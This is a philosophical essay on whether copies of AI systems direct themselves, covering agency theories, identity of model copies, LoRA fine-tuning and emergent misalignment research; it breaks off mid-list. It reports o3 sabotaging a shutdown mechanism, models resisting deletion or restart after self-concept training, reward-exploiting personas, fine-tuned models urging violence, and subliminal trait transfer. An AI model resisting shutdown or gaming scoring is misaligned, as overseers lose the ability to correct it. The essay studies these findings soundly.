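Switching to slow rounds lowers the robot's score under the maker's old objective, *J*, by five points a night, so the switch cannot be explained as a better way to score on that objective. A system that only maximised the old *J* would have had no reason to make the change and some reason to prevent it.

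To direct itself, the robot must change *J* because of what it finds when it evaluates its conduct, and must then judge its later conduct by the new version. A memory fault that produced the same new objective would not count, and neither would a revision by engineers, as with the warehouse fleet.

### Agency that remains after learning stops

Some philosophers think that learning matters to agency even when it produces only better means. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour counts as action only if the agent learned it in the right way. For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in front of it. The bird pecks, finds the pellets tasty, and learns to peck whenever its visual system is in that state. On Dretske's view, the bird now acts on something like a belief that red pellets are there. Daniel Dennett objected that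 evolution or a designer might set up the same connection, and asked why learning should make the difference. Butlin grants that learning is required, partly because a thermostat might otherwise count as an agent.

However, Butlin thinks Dretske's theory counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a program that labels images, learned to respond to patterns that go with pictures of pandas, yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, so the system must learn to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later. AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. A program that learns to play Atari games by Q-learning meets the condition, because it can learn to make a move that scores nothing now but leads to a high score later. Butlin concludes that the game player is an agent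 in a minimal sense and AlexNet is not.

Butlin prefers to judge agency by how a system's outputs came about, so he still counts the game player as an agent after engineers stop training it and fix its weights. It still makes its moves because it learned their instrumental value during training. If agency required the capacity for further learning, the game player would stop being an agent when its training ended. By the same test, he denies agency to a system that engineers trained by supervised learning to copy the game player's moves. The imitator might play just as well, but its training was never sensitive to the moves' consequences.

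On Butlin's account, a copy might already be an agent when the firm installs it, because of learning before release. He did not think this applied to language models trained only to predict the next word, since their outputs during training do not affect their later inputs. He required training in which outputs do have this effect, and a way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs. Makers now use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on tasks with many steps, which seems to meet these requirements.

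None of this makes a frozen copy self-directed. The Atari player does not evaluate whether the game score is worth maximising. If Butlin is right, premise 3 could be true and every copy could still be an agent, but agents of this minimal kind may have learned only better ways to reach a goal that someone else set.

### Dung's five dimensions of agency

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes agency along five dimensions and thinks it is a mistake to look for one property that all agents share. One system can rank higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others. A system is goal-directed if it reliably seeks or maintains certain states, and more so if it chooses actions by calculating the value of their outcomes. It is autonomous if it can start acting without a prompt, and highly autonomous if it also relies on learning and can develop goals that its designer did not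 give it. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Planning requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, and increases with how far ahead the system can plan. Intentionality is the capacity to act for reasons, which Dung attributes to systems that have beliefs and can reflect on their reasons and endorse or reject them.

Applied to the delivery robot, the five dimensions give roughly these results.

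| Dimension | Robot with frozen weights and no saved notes | Robot that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Present | Present, and not necessarily greater |
| Autonomy | Minimal, if it starts its own rounds | High, if it develops goals nobody gave it |
| Efficacy | High, if it works without supervision | The same |
| Planning | Present, if it learned instrumental value in training | Can improve with experience |
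| Intentionality | Possible, if it can examine its reasons while it works | Possible, but learning alone does not supply it |

Learning after release makes the clearest difference to autonomy. Dung's reason, which is close to the argument from origin, is that a system with mostly innate dispositions is still largely under its designer's control. But he allows an autonomous system to have many innate dispositions. Cats are born with many, and he counts them as highly autonomous because they acquire new preferences during their lives. He also holds that agency does not depend on origin, so a designed system can still be an agent.

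A robot could meet Dung's condition for high autonomy without revising any standard, because he uses "goal" in a minimal sense that covers sub-goals, and getting the pass from the porter's desk might be enough. Self-directed agency is closer to what he calls intentionality, since both involve assessing the considerations behind one's conduct. Butlin (2023) argues that some reinforcement learners already act for reasons, because they use a model of their environment to choose actions that will serve their goals. Dung replies that this shows only an advanced form of goal-directedness. A system that acts for reasons in Dung's more demanding sense could assess whether a consideration supports what it is about to do. The delivery robot did something like this when it found that a lack of complaints did not show that its patients were undisturbed.

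### Who supplied the rule for revising?

The robot used *U* to change *J*, and its maker may have supplied *U*. Perhaps the maker told it to look for people its score left out and to change the score to include them. In that case, the robot's concern for sleeping patients serves a more general aim that the maker chose, which is to count everyone affected by the robot's work. The apparently revised standard would be one more sub-goal. If the robot later rewrote *U* by some further rule, one could ask where that rule came from, and so on until the answer was the maker.

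The usual reply to this regress objection is that people inherit their rules for learning as well as their starting values. If a standard is a person's own only when she also chose the rule that led her to it, the rule she used to choose that rule, and so on, then nobody has standards of her own.

A purpose behind a rule does not automatically extend to the rule's results. This weakens the objection that a maker chooses *U* for a purpose, whereas evolution gave people their rules without one. Suppose a religious school teaches its pupils to question everything they hear, hoping to strengthen their faith, and one pupil questions her way out of it. The school gave her the rule for a purpose, but her unbelief is hardly the school's. The contrast with evolution would be even less sharp if machines were built as Dupoux and colleagues plan. They propose a controller that would decide when a machine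 should observe, when it should act and what it should learn from, and they would find the controller's starting state by a process modelled on evolution. Such a machine would owe its rules for learning to selection, though engineers would presumably decide what to select for.

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that an agent comes to own the mechanism behind its actions by learning. His example is a simple program that defends a line against an attacker. Before each move, the attacker shows an arrow, and the program must work out what the arrow means. At first it goes left or right with equal probability. A learning rule then strengthens whichever choices block the attacker, until the program usually moves the right way. Its designers chose its structure, learning rule and initial probabilities, but not the final probabilities, which Räz says belong to the program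 in a rudimentary way. A program with the correct responses wired in from the start would play perfectly, but he denies that it would be an agent at all.

However, Räz's example also shows that a maker may give up little control by letting a system learn. Only one response to each arrow earns a reward, so anyone who knows the game can predict what the program will learn. The designers used training to get almost the same result they could have wired in.

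The same could be true of a rule for revising *J*. A maker might write, "If complaints fall below two a month, count woken patients instead." The robot would then change its objective only as a thermostat changes its target when it switches to a night setting, because the maker would have chosen both objectives and when to switch between them. But if *U* made the robot compare its score with what happened to people and look for a better measure, the result would depend on what the robot found and how it weighed the evidence. It might settle on a measure the maker had never considered, or one the maker disliked.

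Even an open rule like this has to constrain the robot. If the robot could change *J* in any way it liked, it could award itself 1,000 points for standing still. It would then no longer have standards, and it would be odd to call it more self-directed as a result. Revising a standard means finding fault with it, which requires another standard that stays in place for the moment. Like a person, the robot can question each of its standards in turn but cannot suspend them all at once.

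The self-maintenance view offers a better way to defend premise 3. Its defenders can agree that every chain of standards ends in something inherited and still say that it matters where the chain ends. The cheetah's chain ends in hunger, and the cheetah will die if it ignores hunger for long enough. The robot's chain ends in something that matters to the hospital or the maker, and the robot loses nothing by ignoring it. This position is coherent and fits Hooker's theory better than the case for software does. But the argument then depends on the stricter version of premise 2, and any limits on what a copy can learn become irrelevant. If someone rejects that version, the regress alone gives them no reason to say that standards reached by open revision belong to the maker.

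### Revision during a single task

So far we have assumed that a revised standard lasts. Suppose the partners ask the accounting copy to spend a day reconciling a client's accounts. At first it judges its work by speed. At noon, it rereads its work and realises that the client could not follow it, so it writes in its working notes that every entry needs a reason the client would understand. It redoes the morning's work and keeps to the new standard until six o'clock, when the software closes the task and deletes the notes. Its weights have not changed. In the terms of the robot example, the copy kept *J* in its notes, while its frozen weights supplied *U*.

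This could still have been self-direction, even though it was not individual learning, which has to last. The copy evaluated its conduct, changed the standard it was using, and guided its later conduct by the new one. A woman who could no longer form long-term memories might do the same and forget it by the next day, but it would be strange to say that she had not changed her mind.

Butlin cautions that accounts of agency based only on reasoning in the moment don't easily distinguish AlexNet from the Atari player, because neither reasons much before it responds, even though they produce their outputs for very different reasons. This is a fair objection to such accounts of minimal agency. It has less force against an account of self-direction, because neither program evaluates its standards, so neither would count as self-directed.

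A harder question is whether the copy revised a standard or only worked out what the partners already wanted. "Reconcile the accounts" is a vague instruction, and careful employees often discover what such an instruction means by trying to carry it out. The partners could test this by telling the copy that they care only about speed. If it then dropped its concern for the client, it had probably been interpreting their wishes. If it worked quickly, as they asked, but still judged the result to be poor and told them why, its standard would no longer be a guess about what they wanted.

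The end of the task also cuts short the process that Christensen and Hooker describe. The copy cannot use today's discovery to decide what to look for tomorrow, because it will again begin by judging its work by speed. Dung similarly says that chatbots that carry nothing from one conversation to the next are severely limited in how far ahead they can plan. The copy might direct itself for a day at a time without ever getting better at it. If the software saved the notes overnight, the copy could start the next set of accounts with the new standard and find out where that standard fails.

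## Whether an agent must differ from its copies

Suppose the maker had run 1,000 copies on the client's accounts that day, all with the same input and the same random draws. At noon, every copy would have reread its work and written the same new standard in its notes. If a copy running alone would have directed itself by doing this, it is hard to see how 999 others doing the same thing could change that. Yet the argument from standardisation implies that they would, because its premise is that what is shared cannot be one's own.

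### Duplicates and thermostats

Suppose a machine duplicates Maya, a nurse, atom for atom while she sleeps. She and her copy wake in identical rooms with the same memories and the same plan to leave nursing. Each thinks it through and decides to stay. Maya could evaluate her conduct and revise her standards before the duplication, and she still can, because the machine only scanned her. If she no longer directs herself, she lost that ability because of something that happened in another room, with no change in her own body or mind.

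The duplicate's case is more open to dispute, because she never lived the life that formed her values. People who think history matters might deny that those values are authentically hers. But their objection is to how she came to exist, so it does not apply to Maya, even though Maya also has an exact duplicate.

It would be strange if the women began to direct themselves only once they differed. Suppose their rooms are so alike that they stay in step for an hour, until a door slams in one corridor and one of them looks up. One could object that the women were always going to differ soon, but this would imply that neither directed herself during that hour and that both began to when the door slammed.

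The hidden assumption is appealing partly because "shared" has two meanings. If two sisters share a car, there is one car between them and neither has her own. They can also share a love of chess, but then each has her own love of it, and one could lose hers while the other kept it. Aims are usually shared in this second way. If two accounting firms each install the same weights on their own machines, each copy has its own goal-setting states, however similar they are to the other's.

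Two thermostats set to 18 and 22 degrees aim for different temperatures, but neither can evaluate its setting, so the difference does not make either one self-directing. Separate histories would not do so either. A thermostat that learns when a family comes home may end up with a unique schedule, but it still cannot judge whether a warm hallway is worth aiming for.

Differing from one's copies is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for directing oneself, but it can be useful evidence. If two copies began alike and now judge their work by different standards, at least one has changed since release, which counts against the strong reading of premise 3. Agreement is weaker evidence in the other direction, because copies can reach the same conclusion independently. Two hospital robots, for example, might each notice that very ill patients don't complain and conclude that complaints are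 a poor measure of disturbance.

### Replaceability and common control

A defender of the argument could appeal to replaceability instead of difference. The accounting firm could swap its new copy for any other new copy without anyone noticing. But Maya's hospital could also send her duplicate to work in her place, and the patients would be no worse off. Maya would still direct herself, even though the hospital didn't need her in particular. Replaceability may affect how much a copy has to lose, but that point belongs to the argument about self-maintenance, which doesn't depend on copying.

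A better reply is that copies of a standardised system are under common control. They stay alike because one company decides what all of them will be, whereas Maya and her duplicate are alike because of one past event, and nobody is keeping them that way. If a laboratory examined both women every night and reversed any change in their values that it had not approved, there would be good reason to doubt that either directed herself.

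The doubt would be just as strong, though, if the laboratory had only one woman in its care. Sameness is only a clue to control. Two clocks that always agree to the second may be following the same radio signal, or they may both be accurate. The defender is left with the reprogramming objection, which matters most when the maker constantly uses its control. If the maker keeps the weights fixed but lets each copy rewrite its own notes, it has given up some of that control to the copy or its customer.

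### Fish and mice with the same genes

Biologists often use the Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, to study how much animals with the same genes differ. All Amazon mollies are female. They need sperm from a related species to start a pregnancy, but their young are clones of the mother. The newborns need no care, so researchers can separate them on the day they are born.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, split newborn clones into three groups. Some lived behind sponge dividers from birth, where they could smell their neighbours but not see them. Others spent their first 7 or 28 days in groups of four before the researchers separated them. At seven weeks, the researchers put each of the 94 surviving fish into an open tank on four occasions and measured how far it swam in five minutes. They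 then calculated repeatability:

*R* = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

*R* is 1 if each fish always swims its own characteristic distance, and 0 if individuals do not differ consistently. It was about 0.3, even for fish that had lived apart since birth. Living with other fish early in life had no detectable effect on how much the fish varied.

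*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues, 2022) examines when the differences begin. The researchers photographed 26 isolated clones every three seconds, for 11 hours a day, over their first 70 days. Repeatability of swimming speed was already 0.65 on the first day. The early differences grew and predicted how the fish would behave ten weeks later. The researchers could not rule out small differences in the fish's experiences in the hours between birth and their move to the tanks.

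A larger experiment complicates this result. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) followed 107 clones from 13 mothers for four weeks and exposed some of them to the smell of a predator. The exposed fish swam a little more slowly and spent more time near shelter, but they varied from one another as much as the others did. For swimming speed, a fish's mother accounted for about 66% of the variation and individual differences for only 6%. For time near shelter, the figures were 2% and 27%. Repeatability of speed also stayed low for the first three weeks, unlike in the 2022 experiment. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that using more fish and mothers let them separate the mothers' influence from individual differences more accurately. If so, some of the early individuality in the 2022 fish may have come from differences between their mothers.

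Mice show more clearly how animals can become less alike over their lives. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints a 2013 study of 40 inbred female mice that spent three months in one large, varied enclosure. The researchers tracked each mouse with antennas and calculated its "roaming entropy", which is high if the mouse spreads its time evenly over the whole enclosure. Over the three months, the variance between mice in cumulative roaming entropy increased 22-fold.

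Some of that increase comes from adding up four periods to get the cumulative score. If every mouse had kept the same score in each period, the totals would have been four times as far apart as the scores for a single period, with 16 times the variance. But *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* (2023) describes a similar experiment that scored 38 mice separately in each of four 21-night blocks, and the differences between the mice still grew.

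In the 2013 experiment, the mice that roamed more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory (*r* = 0.46). *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018) tested what a varied environment contributes by comparing 40 inbred mice kept in such an enclosure with 40 kept in standard cages. After 105 days, the mice in the enclosure varied more in how they explored and in how many new neurons survived, but not in body weight or blood chemistry. Körholz and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a slightly bolder mouse has different experiences, these change its brain, and the changed brain makes it behave more differently still.

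The fish are only loosely comparable to AI copies because each fish grows its own brain. Their shared genes are more like a shared design and training recipe than shared weights. Two copies of a weights file start out far more alike than any two mollies, and we cannot infer from animal studies how quickly the copies will diverge. But the experiments show that a shared specification does not guarantee identical behaviour, even in a very uniform environment.

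They establish much less about agency. A molly that habitually swims fast has not adopted a standard for how fast it should swim. If all 94 fish in the first experiment had swum exactly the same distance, nobody would have concluded that they were less able to direct themselves than other fish.

### Robots as types and tokens

The hidden assumption also presupposes that the agent is the copy. Philosophers distinguish types from tokens. The word "the" is one type, and each printed "the" on a page is a token of it. Arnold and Scheutz, in *HRI ethics and type-token ambiguity*, apply this distinction to social robots. A care robot belongs to a model line, but it is also the particular machine that has learned how one man likes to be helped out of the bath. Damage, decoration and remembered conversations make a robot more of an individual to the people around it.

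People want both standardisation and individual learning from AI systems. They rely on a robot partly because every robot of its kind follows the same specification, but a companion that remembers nothing about them will seem indifferent. They can also be wrong about which kind of system they are dealing with. In the film *Her*, a man is dismayed to learn that the operating system he loves has thousands of other relationships, whereas Siri's users understand that it would answer a friend's question in much the same way.

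Arnold and Scheutz ask how designers should handle such reactions and leave open what a robot really is. But they say that Amazon's warehouse robots, which share information and navigate together, seem more like one system with many parts than many individuals. They also consider a robot that regards itself as a replaceable token and takes extraordinary actions on that basis. It might enter a burning building because another robot could take over its work. Such a robot would be using its replaceability as a reason, so replaceability looks even less like a bar to self-direction.

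### Weights, instances, memories and characters

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks these quasi-agents are best understood as virtual entities tied to a conversation's memory, and rejects the view that they are abstract models or pieces of hardware.

The hardware is an unpromising candidate for the agent because one conversation can move between many chips, perhaps in different countries. If the chips were the agent, a user might ask one agent a question and get the answer from another. Similarly, a shopper has one online basket throughout, even though many servers may store it at different times. The abstract model is a type, and a type, like the word "the", does not do anything by itself, so whatever acts must be a running system or a collection of them.

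In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) argues that searching for the physical location of the "what" in a language model is interesting but a dead end, and that philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is a belief. This is a fair position if the aim is to find out whether the system has a mind, but for self-direction it matters what persists, because whatever revises a standard must last long enough to act on the new one.

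The AI researcher Jan Kulveit named his essay *The Pando Problem* after an aspen clone in Utah with around 47,000 trunks, which one could count as 47,000 trees or as one. He points out that people who say an AI is scheming or protecting its goals assume that some individual is doing so. When Reinhold Messner climbed Everest, nobody asked whether his body, his mind or his motivation reached the summit, because these go together in a human being. In AI systems they can be separated. The weights remain after a conversation ends, and the same character can appear in many conversations at once.

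For the new accounting copy and the year-old one, the main candidates give different results.

| Candidate for the agent | The two accounting copies would be | A revised standard would last if |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | One agent in two offices | Training changed the weights |
| A running instance | Many short-lived agents | It could not outlast the run |
| An instance with its stored memory | Two agents, only one with a long past | The software saved the revision |
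| The character presented | One agent, if both present the same character | The character changed wherever it appeared |

Asking the model would not settle the matter, since researchers have trained models to identify with different candidates. All four candidates would probably fail Barandiaran and colleagues' individuality condition, because none of them produces and maintains itself.

### Counting agents by their goals

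In their March 2026 article on identifying AIs, Arbel and colleagues propose counting each coherent bundle of beliefs and desires as one agent, rather than starting from any of these candidates. Roughly, mental states belong to the same agent if they work together to produce its actions. They chose this approach because they want the law to be able to deter AI systems directly, which it can do only if a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved.

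They illustrate this with identical twins. Whenever Anna or Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat the twins as two agents. But suppose both are content as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will then willingly confess to Betty's crimes and leave Betty free to carry on. To deter such twins, the law must punish both, as if they were one agent.

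The twins could be equally alike in both versions, but the number of agents changes because their goals are related differently. The same applies to copies of an AI system. Some goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever has them. A woman who wants to climb Kilimanjaro does not get what she wants when her friend climbs it. Suppose 1,000 copies all want the client to receive help. Any copy can satisfy the others by helping, so they might count as one agent. If each copy instead wants to be the one who helps, they are 1,000 rivals, even though their weights are identical.

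In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The evidence is weak, because the added message also made the shutdown sound more final and might have prompted the models to imitate stories about machines that fight to survive.

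Even good tests of behaviour can mislead, since two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a legal solution that does not depend on inspecting those goals. Humans would own "algorithmic corporations" run by AI systems, and these corporations could hold property and be sued. An AI manager that shared control with systems that had different goals would risk the corporation's money and computing power. As a result, they expect groups with coherent goals to form and badly organised ones to run out of resources.

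This approach could work for courts without settling which entities direct themselves. Arbel and colleagues require only that a bundle behave as if it were rationally pursuing goals, which it could do for years without ever evaluating those goals.

### When one agent becomes two

Counting bundles becomes difficult when someone copies one. Suppose the accounting firm duplicates its year-old copy, notes included, and installs the duplicate in a new Leeds office while the original stays in London. Both have the same record of the past year, but they can't both be the agent that did last year's work, because two things identical to a third must be identical to each other. By the following week, their records also differ, because only the London copy's notes mention a client's divorce.

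One answer is that the London copy is the original because it stayed on the same machine, but this is a poor reason if hardware does not identify the agent. Another is that the old agent ended and two new ones began, but then the installation in Leeds destroyed an agent in London that would have survived if the installation had failed. A third follows the philosopher David Lewis, who argued that when a person splits in two, there were two people all along who shared their earlier life. Applied to agents, this avoids the contradiction, but it makes the number of agents last year depend on what the firm did this year.

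Arbel and colleagues add that copying can be partial. The firm might duplicate the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or the whole record of the copy's work. Two branches could also inherit different parts of the original's memory.

Suppose that last November, after evaluating its work, the copy decided to judge its reconciliations by whether clients could follow them. Both branches now use that standard. If Leeds did not exist in November, it did not reach the standard by its own evaluation. But it has the full record of the reasons and can reconsider them, so it is in no worse a position than Maya's duplicate. If the firm had copied only the line "make it clear to the client", Leeds would be more like the warehouse robots that received a lesson overnight without having learned it. Leeds could still make the standard its own by testing it against its own work and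 finding reasons to keep it.

### One agent in many places

If the agent is the model as a whole, the London and Leeds copies are more like one person's two hands than like two people. No copy would direct itself, just as no hand does, but the model still might. Its uniformity would no longer count against it, because we should expect one agent to apply the same standards to all its work, and it would be less unified if its parts followed different ones.

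The maker would still control what that agent learned, as with the warehouse fleet. The arguments from origin and self-maintenance would still apply, but to a single large agent instead of 1,000 small ones.

However, one set of weights probably does not always make one agent. Suppose a buyer and a seller each use a copy of the same model to negotiate over a van. The buyer's copy knows that the buyer would pay £12,000, and the seller's copy is trying to find that out. Neither copy uses what the other knows, and their aims conflict. People have conflicting aims too, but a woman who is torn about buying a van can use everything she knows to weigh both sides. By the bundle test, the two copies are separate agents while they bargain. Warehouse robots that share every observation and work on one joint task are much closer to being a single agent. The same weights might therefore support one agent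 in one deployment and thousands in another.

The hidden assumption fails whether the copies are one agent or many. If they together make up one agent, that agent isn't sharing its standards with anyone else. If each copy is a separate agent, it is in the same position as Maya, who is no less able to direct herself because an exact duplicate of her is in the next room.

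## How far fine-tuning makes copies differ

Maya and her duplicate would soon differ, because brains change with use. Using a language model doesn't change its weights, so its copies keep identical weights until someone trains one of them again.

Suppose the accounting firm fine-tunes its year-old copy on 2,000 memos by its partners. The copy's weights then differ from every other copy's, so the strong reading of premise 3, that copies do not change after release, is false for this copy. The weak reading is that any changes are not the copy's own, and whether that is true depends on how extensive the changes are and who decides on them.

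### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so the firm has a second complete model to store. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs less storage because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on, or adapter.

Inside the network, a weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. If *W*₀ is the original matrix, the adapted copy uses

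*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

where *A* and *B* are two thin matrices and training changes only these. (A constant that scales *BA* is left out here.) The rank, *r*, is the number of rows in *A* and of columns in *B*. Each row of *A* measures how strongly some pattern is present in the input, and the matching column of *B* is what the adapter adds to the output in proportion.

According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), an adapter has *r* × (inputs + outputs) numbers. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8:

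original numbers: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

added numbers: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

The adapter is about 0.4% of the size of the matrix. *B* starts at zero, so the adapted copy at first behaves exactly like the original, and engineers can restore the original at any time by subtracting *BA*. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 complete models.

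Two accounting firms could therefore run different copies from one shared file of original weights, each with its own small adapter. Anyone who identifies the agent with the weights would have to decide whether this is one agent with two attachments or two agents that share most of their weights.

An adapter that changes only 0.4% of the numbers will still affect almost every output if a row of *A* responds to something present in almost every input.

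### Emergent misalignment

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example of narrow training causing a broad change. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated eradicating humanity.

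Other training data can have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter, which would contain only 8,192 numbers for the matrix above.

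Domingues and colleagues tested how much this varies, using eight open-weight models and 13 sets of training data. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out questions from the same domain as the training. For each behaviour, they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before training and 60% after, it has risen 40 points out of a possible 80, which is a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Training the models on the same questions with good answers produced a shift close to zero, so the content of the answers caused the shift, not further training in itself.

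These figures are tentative because the researchers trained each combination only once. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misconduct may be incompetence. Qwen3.8 may have escaped because the adapters left a large part of its unusual architecture untouched.

The study compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on a standard eight-question test. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 in at least one of the eight behaviours. Two firms could each retrain a copy and get the same score from an inspector, yet be using systems that misbehave in quite different ways.

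### How far a change spreads

The evidence suggests that the effects of narrow training vary by degree and do not always extend to a model's whole character. If they did, any fine-tuned copy might be a different agent from the original. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close 822 test questions were to the training data in the original model's internal activity. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). This figure comes from whichever layer of the network gave the best result, but the pattern held in many layers.

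The form of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* whether one could forecast the spread from how well a model had learned its lesson. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, then tested them in others. The two rates followed a straight line after a standard statistical conversion:

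*z*(rate elsewhere) = *a* + *b* × *z*(rate in the training domain)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If *a* is −0.5 and *b* is 0.8, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions will give them to about 31% of home repair questions. If it gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, the figure for home repair rises to about 62%.

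Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so these changes reduced the spread only when the models learned less. Training only the last few layers made the line flatter for unsafe answers. With *b* at 0.4, the model that reaches 84% on medicine would reach only 46% on repairs. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. If that held for accounting, a copy trained to flatter the partners about tax law would probably flatter them about everything else.

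The role a model plays during training also affects how widely it applies what it learns. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers first trained a model in the role of "Playful Mentor" to write as it would in its default role. They then taught it, still as Playful Mentor, to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. A measure of how far this habit stayed confined to the role was −0.1 points for this model, compared with 18.5 for a model that had skipped the first step. A firm that trains its copy in a role very similar to the copy's usual one should therefore expect what the copy learns to show up outside that role.

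Fine-tuning may change a copy partly by removing what it learned earlier. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that further training can overwrite the safe habits a model acquired late in its original training, and that older patterns may then return. A copy that becomes reckless in this way may only have lost a restraint that the other copies still have, without acquiring a new aim.

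### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for such changes inside the network. *Activations* are the numbers that pass through a network as it works, and a persona vector is a direction in them that corresponds to a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to find one from nothing more than a description of the trait. In one version, researchers instruct a model to be evil, then instruct it to be kind, and record its activations each time. The vector is the difference between the averages:

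*v* = average with the trait − average without it

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), *v* would be (2, 0). Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activations while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. For example, subtracting half of *v* from an activation of (2, 4) gives (1, 4). This changes no weights, so it can alter one copy's behaviour for a single conversation.

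The same measurement can show whether fine-tuning has moved a copy towards a trait that nobody intended. Li and colleagues dispute the idea that a misaligned copy has switched to an evil character, because when they simply instructed a model to play such a character, its answers did not depend on how close the question was to any training data.

They also found that the direction of misalignment depends on the training data. In one model, the directions learned from bad medical advice and risky financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity between the directions learned from bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. When the researchers used the insecure-code direction to try to repair the copy trained on medical advice, that copy became more misaligned. Copies of one model can therefore become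 misaligned through different internal changes, so a correction that works for one copy may make another worse.

### Training a model's idea of itself

Fine-tuning can change how a model answers questions about its own replacement. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, researchers trained versions of five open-weight models to identify with different things, such as their weights, their current running process or their goal. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues through a rank-16 adapter. The dialogues stated what "I" referred to and when it would end, but the researchers removed anything that expressed a preference, intention or value.

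The trained versions nevertheless made different choices. Those trained to identify with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the originals to reject an update that would delete those weights. Those trained to identify with the running process were 52 points more likely to reject a restart. Many versions also became more willing to accept changes to things they did not identify with, so the resistance was mostly not a general reluctance to change.

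The researchers then asked about copies. The percentages below are averages over the five models.

| The model identifies with | Calls an identical copy "me" | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated system | Approves making a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (original) | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
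| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Its running process | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

A model trained to identify with its weights usually objected to their deletion, but usually accepted being shut down if an identical copy took over, because its weights would survive in the copy. A model trained to identify with its running process objected in both cases.

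These were all answers to multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and no model could prevent a deletion. The researchers trained each version once, and another language model classified the answers. One of the five originals, gpt-oss-120b, mostly declined to answer such questions and reached a decision in only 20 of 64 responses about replacement, so the first row of the table is less reliable than it looks.

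Even so, a small adapter was enough to give versions of one model opposite attitudes to the same event. The researchers chose the statements that caused this, but they included none of the resulting preferences in the data.

### Traits that copies keep in common

Fine-tuned copies also keep a lot in common. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that, in the experiment with risky financial data, an honesty vector taken from the original Llama model still worked in the misaligned version. Adding it raised that version's score on an honesty test from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, compared with the original's 56.3%. Both versions still represented honesty in much the same way, since the same vector worked in the misaligned one.

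A common origin may also let traits pass between copies unnoticed. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a trait passes through seemingly unrelated data from a "teacher" model to a "student" built on the same base. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure in four steps.

1. They instructed a teacher to love an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
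2. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without showing it the instruction.
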